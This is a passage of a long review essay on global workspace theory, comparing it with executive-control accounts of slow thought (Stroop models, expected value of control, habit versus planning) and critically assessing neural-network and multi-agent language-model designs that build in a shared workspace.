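Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, makes it possible to measure how much a workspace carries separately from how widely it carries it. The method takes a network, picks out a group of nodes as a possible workspace, and treats the other nodes as its surroundings. It then looks for patterns of activity in the group that the surroundings can produce and that also make a difference to the surroundings. These patterns are the group's modes. If *p*ᵢ is mode *i*'s share of their total strength, the effective number of modes is

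D = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Four equally strong modes give D = 4. If one mode has 70% of the strength and the other three have 10% each, D falls to about 2.6. If one mode has all the strength, D is 1.

A similar formula measures breadth. With four modules there are 16 possible routes through the workspace, including those that lead back to the module they started from. Kanai's measure is 1 if traffic spreads evenly over all 16 and 1/16 if it all takes a single route. In a test on an artificial network of 64 nodes, the measures distinguished a four-node workspace that Kanai had planted from decoys. Some decoys only received signals, some only sent them, and another was a densely connected hub that carried nearly the same signal everywhere. So a well-connected region of the brain is not necessarily a workspace.

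These formulas make "widely available" precise but are less useful for defining "limited". D can't exceed the number of nodes in the group, which limits capacity, but Kanai counts more modes in a workspace's favour. D also measures how many independent patterns the group can pass on, not how many thoughts a person can have at one time. Kanai leaves experiments to determine which of these properties conscious access needs.

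### Fodor's problem of relevance

Apart from his complaint about consciousness, Fodor had a worry about rational thought that bears directly on the workspace. He thought that people believe far too many things to search through them all for every small decision. Yet almost anything a person knows could be relevant, and nothing marks the relevant facts in advance. When someone sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella, the forecast matters, but so might the fact that she is getting over a cold, or that the friend she is meeting always carries a spare.

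A module avoids this problem because it consults only its own store of information. General reasoning has no such limit, and analogies are the hardest case because they connect subjects nobody had thought were related. Fodor concluded that this kind of thinking is probably not computation, and that nobody knew what else it could be.

Philosophers call this the frame problem, after the narrower problem of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged, which AI researchers described in 1969. Dennett illustrated the wider version with a story about a robot that has to rescue an object from a room with a bomb in it. Its designers program it to ignore irrelevant facts, but it is still in the room, listing thousands of facts to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

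Shanahan and Baars reply that a large store of beliefs doesn't by itself make search intractable, which in computer science means that the work grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. In a well-organised index, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so finding one entry among a billion takes about 30 steps. But an index helps only someone who knows what to look up, and Shanahan and Baars accept that the brain has no such index.

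Their main answer is that the workspace broadcasts its current content and every module checks in parallel whether it has anything to contribute, so no central process has to search. For example, a module that responds to elephant shapes is always active, and it bids strongly for the workspace when someone looks at an inkblot that resembles an elephant. No process has to compare the blot with everything the person has ever seen, one item at a time. Dennett's robot fails because it deals with irrelevant facts one by one, whereas in a workspace the modules that hold those facts don't bid.

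The argument that this could work for analogies draws on existing computer models. MAC/FAC compares a new situation with everything in memory using a quick, crude test, then examines the best candidates in detail. If every stored case has its own processor, the time this takes depends on how complicated the cases are, not on how many there are. With an older model, ARCS, doubling the number of stored cases could quadruple the work on an ordinary serial computer.

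Shanahan and Baars concede that other parallel designs would suit MAC/FAC just as well as a workspace. They put more weight on another model, LISA. It activates one statement at a time in a small working memory while everything in long-term memory responds in parallel, which does look like a broadcast. LISA also reproduces some human weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the order of incoming information, and this is some evidence that people find analogies in a similar way.

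This is a good answer to the claim that the search would take too long, though it depends mostly on parallel processing. The broadcast gets all the modules working on the same problem and lets one module's output prompt a response from another. The second effect matters because a fact with no obvious connection to clouds may have an obvious connection to whatever the clouds first bring to mind.

It is much less clear how a module could detect that its information is relevant. This is easy for the elephant module, because the blot looks like an elephant. But clouds don't look like a friend's habit of carrying a spare umbrella, so a module that stores this habit couldn't rely on resemblance. Shanahan and Baars say that each module can score its own relevance, but they don't explain how it would calculate the score or how scores from very different modules could be comparable. So they have divided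 Fodor's problem into many smaller ones, some of which may be as hard as the original.

### Carruthers: inner speech joins the modules

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a different answer in *On Fodor's Problem*. He accepts that the mind consists largely of modules and argues that language connects them. People can talk about what any module produces, so the language module has to receive information from all the others, and grammar lets it combine that information. For example, one module might provide "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left", and another "The toy is by the blue wall". The language module can insert an adjective from one sentence into the other to get "the long blue wall".

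The person then says the combined sentence silently. The brain processes this imagined speech much as it processes heard speech, so the meaning reaches all the modules again, and each can draw its own conclusions. Repeating the cycle could lead to ideas that no module would have reached alone. To explain wholly new ideas, Carruthers adds a mechanism that generates suppositions, such as a child's that a banana is a telephone.

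People also need to decide which of these sentences to believe. Carruthers suggests that they use the methods they already use to judge what others tell them. Someone who hears that buffaloes are dangerous can search memory for what she knows about buffaloes and about harmless things and look for conflicts, which is far less work than checking every belief. Similarly, listeners start with the most obvious interpretation of a remark and stop when they find one that is good enough. People who reason this way will miss things, but Carruthers thinks Fodor set the standard too high by comparing everyday thought with science, which has libraries, many contributors and sometimes centuries to get things right.

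Carruthers agrees with Baars that perceptions and inner speech reach many modules, but they disagree about how information from different modules gets combined. Baars gives language no special role in this, and broadcasting two contents one after the other doesn't by itself produce a thought that contains both. Carruthers's account is more complete here because the structure of a sentence specifies what belongs with what. He also discusses how people choose what to believe, which Shanahan and Baars leave out.

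He is less convincing on how people find relevant information in the first place. A search for beliefs about buffaloes won't find the kind of surprising analogy that worried Fodor, in which the two subjects share no concept. And a rule that starts with the most obvious interpretation works only if something has already made the right interpretation obvious. The parallel matching in MAC/FAC and LISA handles this part of the problem better.

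It is also doubtful that all combining happens in words. Someone working out whether a sofa will go round a bend in the stairs combines its shape, the width of the stairs and a sequence of movements, and may do it entirely in images. Shanahan and Baars mention that a format based on perception could carry the information that general reasoning needs. Carruthers's proposal is more plausible for the kinds of thinking that only humans seem to do, which he set out to explain. Dehaene similarly thinks that the basic mechanism of conscious access is much the same in humans and other animals, but that humans have richer contents to put into it because only they can combine symbols into ever larger structures, as in language, mathematics and music.

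## The case that control does the work, and why control is slow

The central neurons in Dehaene's Stroop simulation served mainly to favour one process over another. Many psychologists call this executive control and explain it without mentioning consciousness. If they are right, the benefit of slow, deliberate thought comes from control, and awareness may only accompany it.

### Habits compete, and control favours one

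In Norman and Shallice's influential model, each practised action has a schema, a stored routine that starts when the right trigger appears. Sights, sounds and earlier actions activate many schemas at once, and those that conflict inhibit each other until one wins. This competition is enough for a familiar drive, where the right schema is nearly always the strongest.

For harder cases, Norman and Shallice add a supervisory system. It influences action only by adding activation to some schemas and taking it away from others, and the same competition then settles what the person does. This explains a common kind of slip, in which someone who means to stop at a shop on the way home gets distracted and drives straight past. Without extra activation, the schema for stopping loses to the one for the usual drive home.

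A supervisor that knows which schema to favour sounds a lot like another person inside the head. Later models replace it with something simpler. The standard test of these models is the Stroop task. In Stroop's original experiment, people took 74% longer to name the ink colour when the word named a different colour, according to *Information Theory and Cognition*. Ink colour has much less effect on reading. According to Cohen (2017), psychologists explained this difference by treating reading as automatic and colour naming as controlled.

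Musslick and Cohen's *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* describes a network in which colours and words each have a pathway to speech. Units that represent the current task send extra activation to the colour pathway so that it can override the more practised reading pathway. These units need not be dedicated to control. The idea of colour acts as a control signal when someone names the colour of a word's ink, but it is ordinary content when someone judges whether two objects differ in colour.

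A similar model, reviewed in Maia and Cleeremans's *Consciousness*, shows how a goal can persist. People watch a stream of letters and press the left button for an X that follows an A, and the right button for anything else. In the model, an A switches on a unit that represents "left if X comes next", and this unit stays active after the A has gone. When the X appears, it activates both responses, which compete, and the unit favours the left one.

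These models don't refer to awareness, but Maia and Cleeremans point out that they closely resemble simulations of the global workspace. The two theories may describe much the same mechanism and differ on which part of it matters. The control models explain well how a system favours one process once it has a representation of the task, but in the simple versions the modeller supplies that representation. A person can build one from an instruction heard a few seconds ago, which is the kind of new combination a workspace is supposed to make possible.

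### Why people do demanding tasks one at a time

When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, people are slow to respond to the second, and the delay grows as the gap between the signals shrinks. Many psychologists attribute this to a central mechanism that can handle only one task at a time. Musslick and Cohen doubt this explanation because the brain does so much else in parallel, and because it doesn't explain why the central mechanism should be so limited.

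On their account, tasks interfere because they use the same representations, and people do them one at a time to avoid mistakes. So control responds to this limit rather than causing it.

A large benefit of sharing representations is that people learn faster. Someone who can read can learn in a minute to press a different key for each of several words, because the brain already represents the words and only has to link them to hand movements. Sharing also helps people generalise. Nobody sees a bird fly and lay an egg at the same moment, so a learner can connect the two facts only by using the same representation of birds on both occasions. Engineers get the same benefit when they train one neural network on several related tasks.

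Musslick and Cohen illustrate this drawback with an example. A person sees the word "green" in red ink and has to say the colour of the ink while pressing the key for the word. One task goes from colour to voice and the other from word to hand, so they seem compatible. But the person can also read aloud, and reading links the two tasks because it has the same input as the key task and the same output as colour naming.

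Suppose the connection from colour to speech has a strength of 1, and the connection from word to speech has a strength of 2 because it is better practised. The score for saying a word is the connection strength multiplied by how active the representation is.

- **Naming only.** Control keeps the colour at 1 and turns the word down to 0.2. "Red" scores 1 and "green" scores 0.4, so the person correctly says "red".
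- **Both tasks, shared representation.** The key task needs the word at 1. Now "green" scores 2 and "red" still scores 1, so the person says "green", which is wrong.
- **Both tasks, separate representations.** The key task has its own representation of the word, with no link to speech. The one used for reading can stay at 0.2, and the person gets both tasks right.

With a shared representation, the person has to name the colour first and press the key afterwards. Separate representations remove the conflict but take longer to learn. Learning them could be what happens when a controlled task becomes automatic. Musslick and Cohen cite studies in which practice at doing two tasks together reduced or eliminated the delay, and brain imaging studies in which people improved more when the neural patterns for the two tasks became more distinct.

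Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when learning faster is worth having to do tasks one at a time. Each correct task earns one point, but people who do tasks in turn lose *C* points on the second task, 2*C* on the third, and so on. Suppose someone has 1,000 trials, half with one task and half with two. Shared representations take 200 trials to learn and separate ones take 600, and for simplicity, the person scores nothing while learning. With separate representations, the person averages 1.5 points over the last 400 trials, for a total of 600. With shared ones, even if the delay makes the second task worthless (*C* = 1), the person averages 1 point over the last 800 trials, for a total of 800. Separate representations give a higher total only after 1,400 trials.

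In a large share of the conditions Sagiv and colleagues studied, their simulated learner chose the faster route and gave up a better long-run result. Based on earlier work with networks, they assumed that shared representations are faster to learn, rather than deriving this. Musslick and Cohen acknowledge that, as far as they knew, nobody had directly tested their central prediction that the amount of sharing determines how much performance on a new task drops when it is combined with another.

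Still, this account could explain why the workspace holds so little, which the saving in translators does not explain. If two contents use the same neurons, they can get mixed up. For example, when a red car and a grey house activate the same set of colour neurons, the brain can't tell which object is red unless it attends to them one at a time. A format that every module shares would have this problem everywhere. Engineers can easily avoid it in an artificial network by copying the whole network and giving each copy its own task.

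### How much control is worth using

People also hold back when they have only one task, and usually concentrate harder only if it pays. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2013 that the brain treats control as a kind of investment. The expected value of a control setting is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability under that setting, minus the cost of the setting itself:

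EVC(setting) = Σ P(outcome | setting) × value(outcome) − cost(setting)

*Understanding cingulotomy’s therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* distinguishes a setting's identity from its intensity. Switching from naming colours to reading words changes the identity, and concentrating harder on the colours changes the intensity.

Suppose a person sees the word "green" printed in red ink and earns a prize for naming the ink colour correctly, but nothing for an error. The probabilities and costs below are invented, and all amounts are in cents.

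| Control | Chance of a correct answer | Cost | EVC for a 10-cent prize | EVC for a 50-cent prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Moderate | 90% | 2 | 7 | 43 |
| High | 98% | 4 | 5.8 | 45 |

Moderate control is best for the small prize, because its net value is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Concentrating as hard as possible is best for the large prize. If the word and the ink color agree, reading the word gives the right answer anyway, so control adds little.

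Mental effort would also be wasted if the reward didn't depend on performance. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies that varied the reward and how much effort affected the chance of getting it. People performed best when they expected a high reward and expected their effort to matter. People also tend to respond faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and accurately when poor performance brings a penalty. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* attributes both patterns to the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

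The formula doesn't explain why control has a drawback. Musslick and Cohen suggest that the drawback is slower switching between tasks. They picture each task as a well and the state of the brain as a ball. Concentrating harder deepens the well, so distractions are less likely to knock the ball out, but moving it to another well takes longer. In simulations, the depth that earns the most reward is shallower when tasks change often. So people may limit their concentration to stay ready for another task, and not because they are running out of mental energy.

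*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* presents the theory as explaining control without a little person who does the controlling. The theory only partly achieves this, because something still has to find the best setting. Finding it is easy in a table with three rows, but a real task may involve many processes that control could adjust at once. *Cognitive Control as a Multivariate Optimization Problem* (2022) examines how people choose among so many possibilities. If that search needed executive control, the theory would still have to explain the control used in the search.

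### Habit or planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) modeled a related choice, between following a habit and making a plan. The habit system stores one number for each action in each situation, which reflects how well that action has turned out in the past. The planning system stores what leads to what, and works out the consequences of each action when it needs them.

The difference shows when an outcome loses its value. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food press it less after experimenters make the food unappealing, but rats trained for much longer often keep pressing. A planner adjusts immediately, whereas a stored number changes only after the animal has experienced the worse outcome several times.

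Daw and his colleagues suggest that each system also estimates the uncertainty of its own answer, and that the less uncertain system takes control. Early on, planning has the advantage because one new fact can improve the estimate for every route that depends on it. But each step of a long calculation adds some error that practice doesn't remove. To use invented numbers, after ten trips to a new office a driver's uncertainty might be 9 for habit and 4 for planning. After a thousand trips it might be 1 for habit and 2 for planning, so habit takes over. The model also implies that planning should keep control for longer when the goal is only a step away, because a short calculation adds little error.

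Planning quickly becomes harder as the number of choices grows. In Shea and Frith's example, five choices with two options each make 32 possible sequences. People cope by ignoring some branches, so they sometimes miss the best sequence. When a second task competes for their attention, they rely more on habit.

One weakness of the model is that a planner seems to need to make the plan before it can know how uncertain the answer is. Comparing uncertainties could then prevent mistakes, but it wouldn't save effort. The expected value of control includes effort, so the two theories are better together than alone. Neither calculation includes a term for awareness.

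### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick out one option from 1,024.

An expert typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. This rate includes only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same.

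Other skills give similar figures. One champion looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Another champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at 17.7 bits per second. Estimates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at 28 to 50 bits per second, so 10 is only a rough guide. But the light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in around 100 million times as much information as people use.

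Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. Blindfolded solvers spend about as long studying the cube beforehand as turning it, and people who memorise cards hardly need to move. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher rate. He still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly points out that turning one face of the cube takes precise coordination of muscles, touch and vision, but the measure counts only the choice of which face to turn. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster stream of plans or meanings that never shows in what they do.

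Typing is a highly practised skill, and experts slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore depends partly on automatic processing. It describes what the whole person achieves at a task, so it isn't a measure of executive control either.

The ratio of 100 million is also less mysterious given that most of what reaches a typist's eye is irrelevant to typing. It is harder to explain why people can't do several demanding things at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine many lines at the same time would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that the brain has too few neurons for this, because a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple perceptual decisions and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. They find no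 convincing proposal for what other resource could be scarce.

Musslick and Cohen's theory may explain why control is slow, because adding neurons doesn't help if tasks still share representations. Sagiv and colleagues note that even a modest overlap drastically limits how many tasks a network can do at once, almost regardless of the network's size. But the theory doesn't predict whether the rate should be 10 bits per second or 100.

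Zheng and Meister suggest that the prefrontal cortex may need its neurons to switch between tasks. Making tea involves about 45 small subtasks, and a driver who glances from the mirror to the road needs different information each time. If they are right, much of the machinery for slow thought serves to change what the brain is working on, as the control theories would lead us to expect.

### What awareness adds

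Popular accounts divide the mind into two systems, one fast, automatic and unconscious, and the other slow, deliberate and conscious. If this were right, control and awareness would always occur together, and it would hardly matter which of them produced the benefits of conscious executive control.

In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue against this division. They say that being conscious, intended, controllable and effortful are separate features, and that the evidence doesn't show that they occur together. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, but a two-system theory allows only two. Someone driving home intends to go there but steers with little effort. Someone doing the Stroop task doesn't intend to read the word but is well aware of it. Defenders such as Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich reply that a single feature, the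 need for working memory, defines the slower kind of thinking, and that the others are only typical of it. This defence is reasonable, but it means that we can't infer that a process is conscious just because it is deliberate.

Shea and Frith's separation of awareness from control avoids much of the problem. They use it to distinguish three types of cognition:

- Type 0 is automatic processing of information that the person is unaware of, such as adjusting a reach when the target moves.
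- Type 1 is automatic processing of information that the person is aware of, such as answering "ten cents" to the puzzle about the bat and ball.
- Type 2 is deliberate processing of information that the person is aware of, such as checking that answer.

They leave open whether types 1 and 2 are separate systems or two ends of a continuum.

Comparing types 0 and 1 shows what awareness might add. Shea and Frith hypothesize that awareness helps people combine information from areas they haven't learned to connect. In one experiment, people quickly corrected a reach when the target changed position, but not when it changed colour. A colleague's ringing phone could be a good reason to reach with the other hand, but a process that has only used the target's position and motion can't use that information.

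Awareness also has drawbacks. The more information might be relevant, the harder it is to calculate the best response, and people seem to cope by keeping less information about each item. For example, people who see an ambiguous word without awareness respond faster to words related to either meaning, but if they see it consciously, they respond faster only to words related to the meaning that fits the context. Awareness can even make people less accurate. A hollow mask looks like a normal face, so people misjudge the position of a small target on it, but their hands go to the right place when they reach for it quickly.

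Deliberate processing mainly gives people time to work through a problem in steps when the quick answer is wrong. On this view, awareness brings unfamiliar pieces of information together, and control then deals with them in order.

Shea and Frith also raise the possibility that deliberate thought is just a chain of automatic steps, each of which starts from the conscious result of the last. People would then think slowly because they can be aware of so little at once, and the limit would lie in conscious access rather than control. Musslick and Cohen's theory implies instead that people could do two tasks together without doing either worse, even while aware of both, as long as the tasks shared no representations. The success of the trained volunteers who held digits in mind while sorting words seems to fit this theory better. But they may have needed to think of the digits only now and then,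 between words, so the result doesn't rule out a limit on awareness.

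## The case for building a workspace into AI systems

If a shared workspace helps people combine what they know in new ways, it might do the same for an AI system. Engineers who build one usually make it narrow on purpose. This choice needs justification, because they could easily give an artificial network a wider workspace.

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues argue that a narrow channel improves the modules that use it. Modules that can't share everything have to do most of their work alone, so they should specialise. They also have to read the same few contents, so training should push them towards a common language. According to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), a common language lets one module replace another as the sender or receiver of a message.

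The third expected benefit is in unfamiliar situations. Goyal and colleagues imagine a driving system that registers a thud under the wheels for the first time. No module has learned to send a signal about thuds to any other. But if all the modules read one channel, a signal that something new has happened can reach both the steering and the radio and override what they were doing.

A workspace might not help, because its narrow channel could lose information that some module needs. If a system with a workspace does perform better, the cause could be the narrow channel, the broadcast, or the extra parameters and computation that came with the workspace. Finding out which requires comparisons that change only one of these at a time.

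### From blackboards to the consciousness prior

The idea has gone back and forth between AI and psychology. *MIRA* (2019) traces global workspace theory to the blackboard programs of early AI. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that Soar and ACT-R, two long-running computer models of human thought, have something similar, a store that otherwise separate modules can all use, with precise rules for access. Stan Franklin, one of Baars's co-authors, later built the theory's cycle of competition and broadcast into a program called LIDA. These systems worked on symbols, and Goyal and colleagues criticize the older approach for not explaining well how the modules could learn.

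Bengio (2017) brought the idea to neural networks in *The Consciousness Prior*. A prior is an assumption that a designer builds into a learning system before training. Bengio's assumption is that a conscious thought combines only a few concepts but can still be a true or useful statement about the world. By "conscious" he meant access, and he set felt experience aside.

His design has two main parts:

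*h*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

*c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is what the system observes at time *t*, and *h*ₜ is a very large vector containing everything it currently represents. Attention picks a few elements of *h*ₜ to form the much smaller "conscious state" *c*ₜ, and random noise *z*ₜ varies the choice. Another network then scores how well an earlier conscious state fits what the system represents later.

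Bengio gives the example of a pile of blocks. Nobody can predict where each block will land, but it may be easy to predict that the pile will fall. A system that learns from such predictions should come to represent "the pile will fall" separately from the details. But he notes that if accurate prediction were the only goal, the system would attend to whatever is trivial to predict. He leaves open what else should train the attention, and reports no experiments.

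### How modules share a few slots

Goyal, Bengio and colleagues built a workspace that a network can learn to use. It has a few slots, each holding a vector, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix *M*. The current states of the modules form the rows of a second matrix, *R*. Each stage of processing has four steps.

**Writing.** This works like attention in a transformer. The slots send the queries, and each module offers a key along with a value, the content it can contribute:

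*M′* = softmax((*MW*q)(*RW*e)ᵀ / √*d*) *RW*v

The three *W* matrices are learned, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns each slot's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a slot's scores are 2 for a module that detects loud sounds, 1 for one that tracks the lane and 0 for one that runs the radio. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. In a stricter version, only the modules with the highest scores can write to the slot. If two can write, their weights become 73% and 27%, and the radio module contributes nothing.

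**Keeping.** The slots don't start afresh each time. Two learned gates, *I* and *F*, set how much new content comes in and how much old content stays:

*M*new = *I* × tanh(*M′*) + *F* × *M*old

**Reading.** Now the modules send the queries and the slots offer keys and values. Module *k* adds what it reads to its own state:

*h*ₖ ← *h*ₖ + Σⱼ *s*ₖⱼ*v*ⱼ

The weight *s*ₖⱼ increases with how well module *k*'s query matches slot *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the slot's value. Every module can read every slot, but each reads mostly from the slots that best match its query.

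**Updating.** Each module processes its new state, and the next stage begins.

A workspace can also save computation. If *n* modules all attend to each other, they make *n*² comparisons. With a workspace of *m* slots, they make *nm* comparisons to write and *nm* to read. In one of the tests, the network divides an image into 256 patches and has 8 slots, so the number of comparisons falls from 65,536 to 4,096.

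In that test, however, each "module" is just one patch of the image. Goyal and colleagues treat every position in a transformer's input as a specialist, but all positions share the same weights, so they are hardly specialists in Baars's sense. Other versions of the design have separate modules with their own weights.

### What the shared slots add

In one task, the network processes a video of objects moving around and covering each other, then identifies which of 36 squares a target object ends up in. An ordinary transformer was right 70.8% of the time. Replacing direct attention with a workspace raised this to 71.3%, or 71.1% when only five positions could write to it. Results varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. A transformer with more parameters scored 70.2%.

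A task with bouncing balls gives much clearer results. The network predicts how the balls will move, and a separate score measures how well it keeps the balls apart in its internal representation, with 1 as a perfect score. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots:

| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
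| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Ten slots do much worse than five. This is the best evidence in the paper that narrowness itself helps, because if extra capacity or computation explained the gain, ten slots should do at least as well. But two slots do worse than no workspace at all, so a designer has to find the right width, and a width that suits bouncing balls may not suit other tasks.

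Two other comparisons used questions about the shapes in a picture. In the first, the positions attended to each other directly twice per layer, which gave them a second round of communication without a shared channel. The results were clearly worse than with the workspace. In the second, wiping the workspace's slots at every layer made the model learn much more slowly. So part of the benefit comes from memory that lasts across layers, rather than from narrowness or broadcast.

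The results on the video task support the same conclusion. The Set Transformer, an earlier design, also passes information through a few vectors and back to every position, but doesn't carry those vectors from layer to layer. It scored only 65.3%.

The workspace also helped some networks with separate modules. On Atari games, the median score was 11–13% higher with the workspace than with direct communication between modules, both on the games used for initial training and on new ones after further training. A modular transformer with the workspace was also better at predicting the next word of a text than one of about the same size without it, though the version without it was poor at the task.

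### Translating between networks through a common space

Goyal and colleagues train all the modules together. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) instead propose connecting existing networks, such as one for images, one for language and one for movement. Each network has a latent space, in which similar things have similar vectors. The workspace is another latent space that connects them. For each network, an encoder *e* maps vectors from its latent space into the workspace, and a decoder *d* maps vectors from the workspace back into its latent space.

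To translate a vector *a* from network A to network B, the system computes *d*B(*e*A(*a*)). Researchers could train this on matched pairs, such as pictures with captions, but often there are none. No particular smell goes with a given moment in a video game, for example. So VanRullen and Kanai rely mainly on cycle-consistency, which means that a translation there and back should return the original:

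*d*A(*e*B(*d*B(*e*A(*a*)))) ≈ *a*

This isn't enough on its own. A system that turned every picture of a cat into the word "dog", and that word back into a picture of a cat, would pass. The method is plausible because different latent spaces tend to have a similar shape. In most languages, "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "machine", so a system can line up two spaces by their geometry. VanRullen and Kanai also recommend using matched pairs wherever they exist.

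Attention determines which networks connect to the workspace. The current task produces a query, and a network with a matching key connects. A very strong or surprising input has a "master key" that connects it whatever the task. The workspace then translates the content into the format of every other network. For instance, the sight of a tiger produces both the word "tiger" and a plan to run, but the system speaks or runs only if the network for speech or movement is also connected.

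This workspace does the translating itself, unlike Dehaene and Naccache's, so the design needs fewer translators, as expected from a common format. The common space should be about as large as one network's latent space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than all the networks' latent spaces combined, so that the networks have to compete for it.

VanRullen and Kanai predict that each network will get better at its own job once it is connected, especially on unusual inputs, and that the system will be able to combine networks for new tasks. This is a good test because it compares the same networks with and without the connection. They don't say how the attention should learn what to select, the problem Bengio had left open. Parts of the plan now exist. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions a 2025 system that learned to map between a vision network and a language network through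 a shared workspace, without changing either network.

### Adding one at a time

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) tests whether a workspace helps a network carry out steps in sequence. The task is to add two numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The system has an input module that reads a digit, a module that adds one, and an output module. To work out 2 + 3, it should load the 2 into the workspace, use the add-one module three times, and send the result to the output module.

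A small recurrent network, the router, controls the sequence. At each of 20 time steps it sets three gates that add up to 1, and the workspace becomes a weighted mix of what the modules send:

workspace(*t*) = *g*input × input + *g*add × add-one(*g*add × workspace(*t* − 1)) + *g*output × output

The router learned the right sequence for every pair of numbers and reached 100% accuracy. When the system had to read handwritten digits and learn the add-one step itself, accuracy was 90%.

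They then tested the system on numbers left out of training, for example by training it to add the numbers 1 to 7 and testing it on adding 9. The workspace model beat both a recurrent network and a transformer in all but one of these tests, with fewer parameters. Its internal states also moved up one step at a time, like someone counting, while the other two networks seemed to jump to a memorised answer.

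Extra parameters can't explain this, but the bottleneck and the broadcast may not either. In the tests on new numbers, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen gave their model a hand-designed add-one module, so it had a perfect counting step from the start, while the other models had to learn one. A fair comparison would give the recurrent network the same module without a workspace, or make the workspace model learn the step in these tests too.

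The router also receives no information about what is in the workspace. Its only input is the number to add, and it learns how long to keep each gate open. The experiment is good evidence that chaining a reliable step generalises better than memorising sums, but much weaker evidence about whether the steps need to pass through a workspace.

### Removing the workspace

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, removed parts of a workspace to see what would fail. Simulated agents moved around a small room, saw two cues, and had to report each one later. With all four workspace slots, they got both reports right in 99.5% of episodes. This fell to 28.1% with two slots and to zero with none.

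That result is weaker evidence for a workspace than it looks, because Phua wired the agents so that the cues reached them only through the workspace. Two comparison agents without a workspace, one of which had its own memory, did little better than chance, but they couldn't have done better because they never received the cues. The experiment lacked a comparison with an agent that had ordinary memory and could see the cues.

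The result with two slots is also hard to interpret. There were only two cues, so two slots may have been enough for the task. Phua reduced the number of slots after training, and the agents may have failed because they had learned to read four.

Phua also added random noise to the workspace. Noise at only 4% of the normal signal lowered accuracy from 100% to 75%, and Phua concluded that a broadcast amplifies noise. But in these agents, the workspace contents went directly to the one network that chose the next action, so noise there would affect the decision regardless of how many other modules received the broadcast.

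Agents with an extra module that monitored their own state were much more robust to noise, and stayed above 80% when the noise was half as strong as the signal. They remained robust when Phua switched the monitor off, so something else about their design or training must have helped. A learned bottleneck after the workspace didn't help. VanRullen and Kanai had expected a workspace to make systems more robust to unusual inputs, rather than to noise in the workspace itself.

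### A workspace for a group of language models

In the designs so far, the workspace is part of a neural network. Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, instead proposes one for a group of language-model agents that communicate in text. Shang's starting point is that when two copies of the same model talk to each other, they soon repeat themselves and agree about everything. The proposed system gives agents different roles and runs in cycles of four phases:

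1. An attention agent searches long-term memory for anything relevant to the current situation.
2. A generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5.
3. A fourth agent picks the winner and decides whether to answer or keep thinking.
4. The winning thought goes into short-term memory, where all the agents can read it in the next cycle.

To stop the group going in circles, Shang adjusts the generator's temperature, which sets how random its output is:

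*T* = *T*base + *α*e^(−*βH*)

*H* is meant to measure how varied the group's thoughts are. With a base temperature of 0.7, *α* of 0.5 and *β* of 1, the temperature rises to 1.2 when *H* is zero, but only to about 0.83 when the thoughts are spread evenly over four topics (*H* = ln 4). But Shang's formula for *H* measures only how evenly the latest thought is spread across topics. A clear thought about one new topic could therefore produce a low *H*, as if the group were stuck.

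Shang says that agents respond to the broadcast when it contains something relevant to them, whereas agents using a passive blackboard have to check it. In the published procedure, though, the agents run in the same order every time, which is closer to a pipeline than to a competition between modules.

Shang reports no experiments, so there is no gain to explain yet. If the system did beat a single model, the first explanation to check would be extra computation, because each cycle calls a language model at least four times. One useful test would compare the system with a single model that writes and criticises its own drafts using the same number of tokens. Another would compare it with the same agents using an ordinary shared file, to see whether the broadcast adds anything.

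### Testing whether a network uses its workspace

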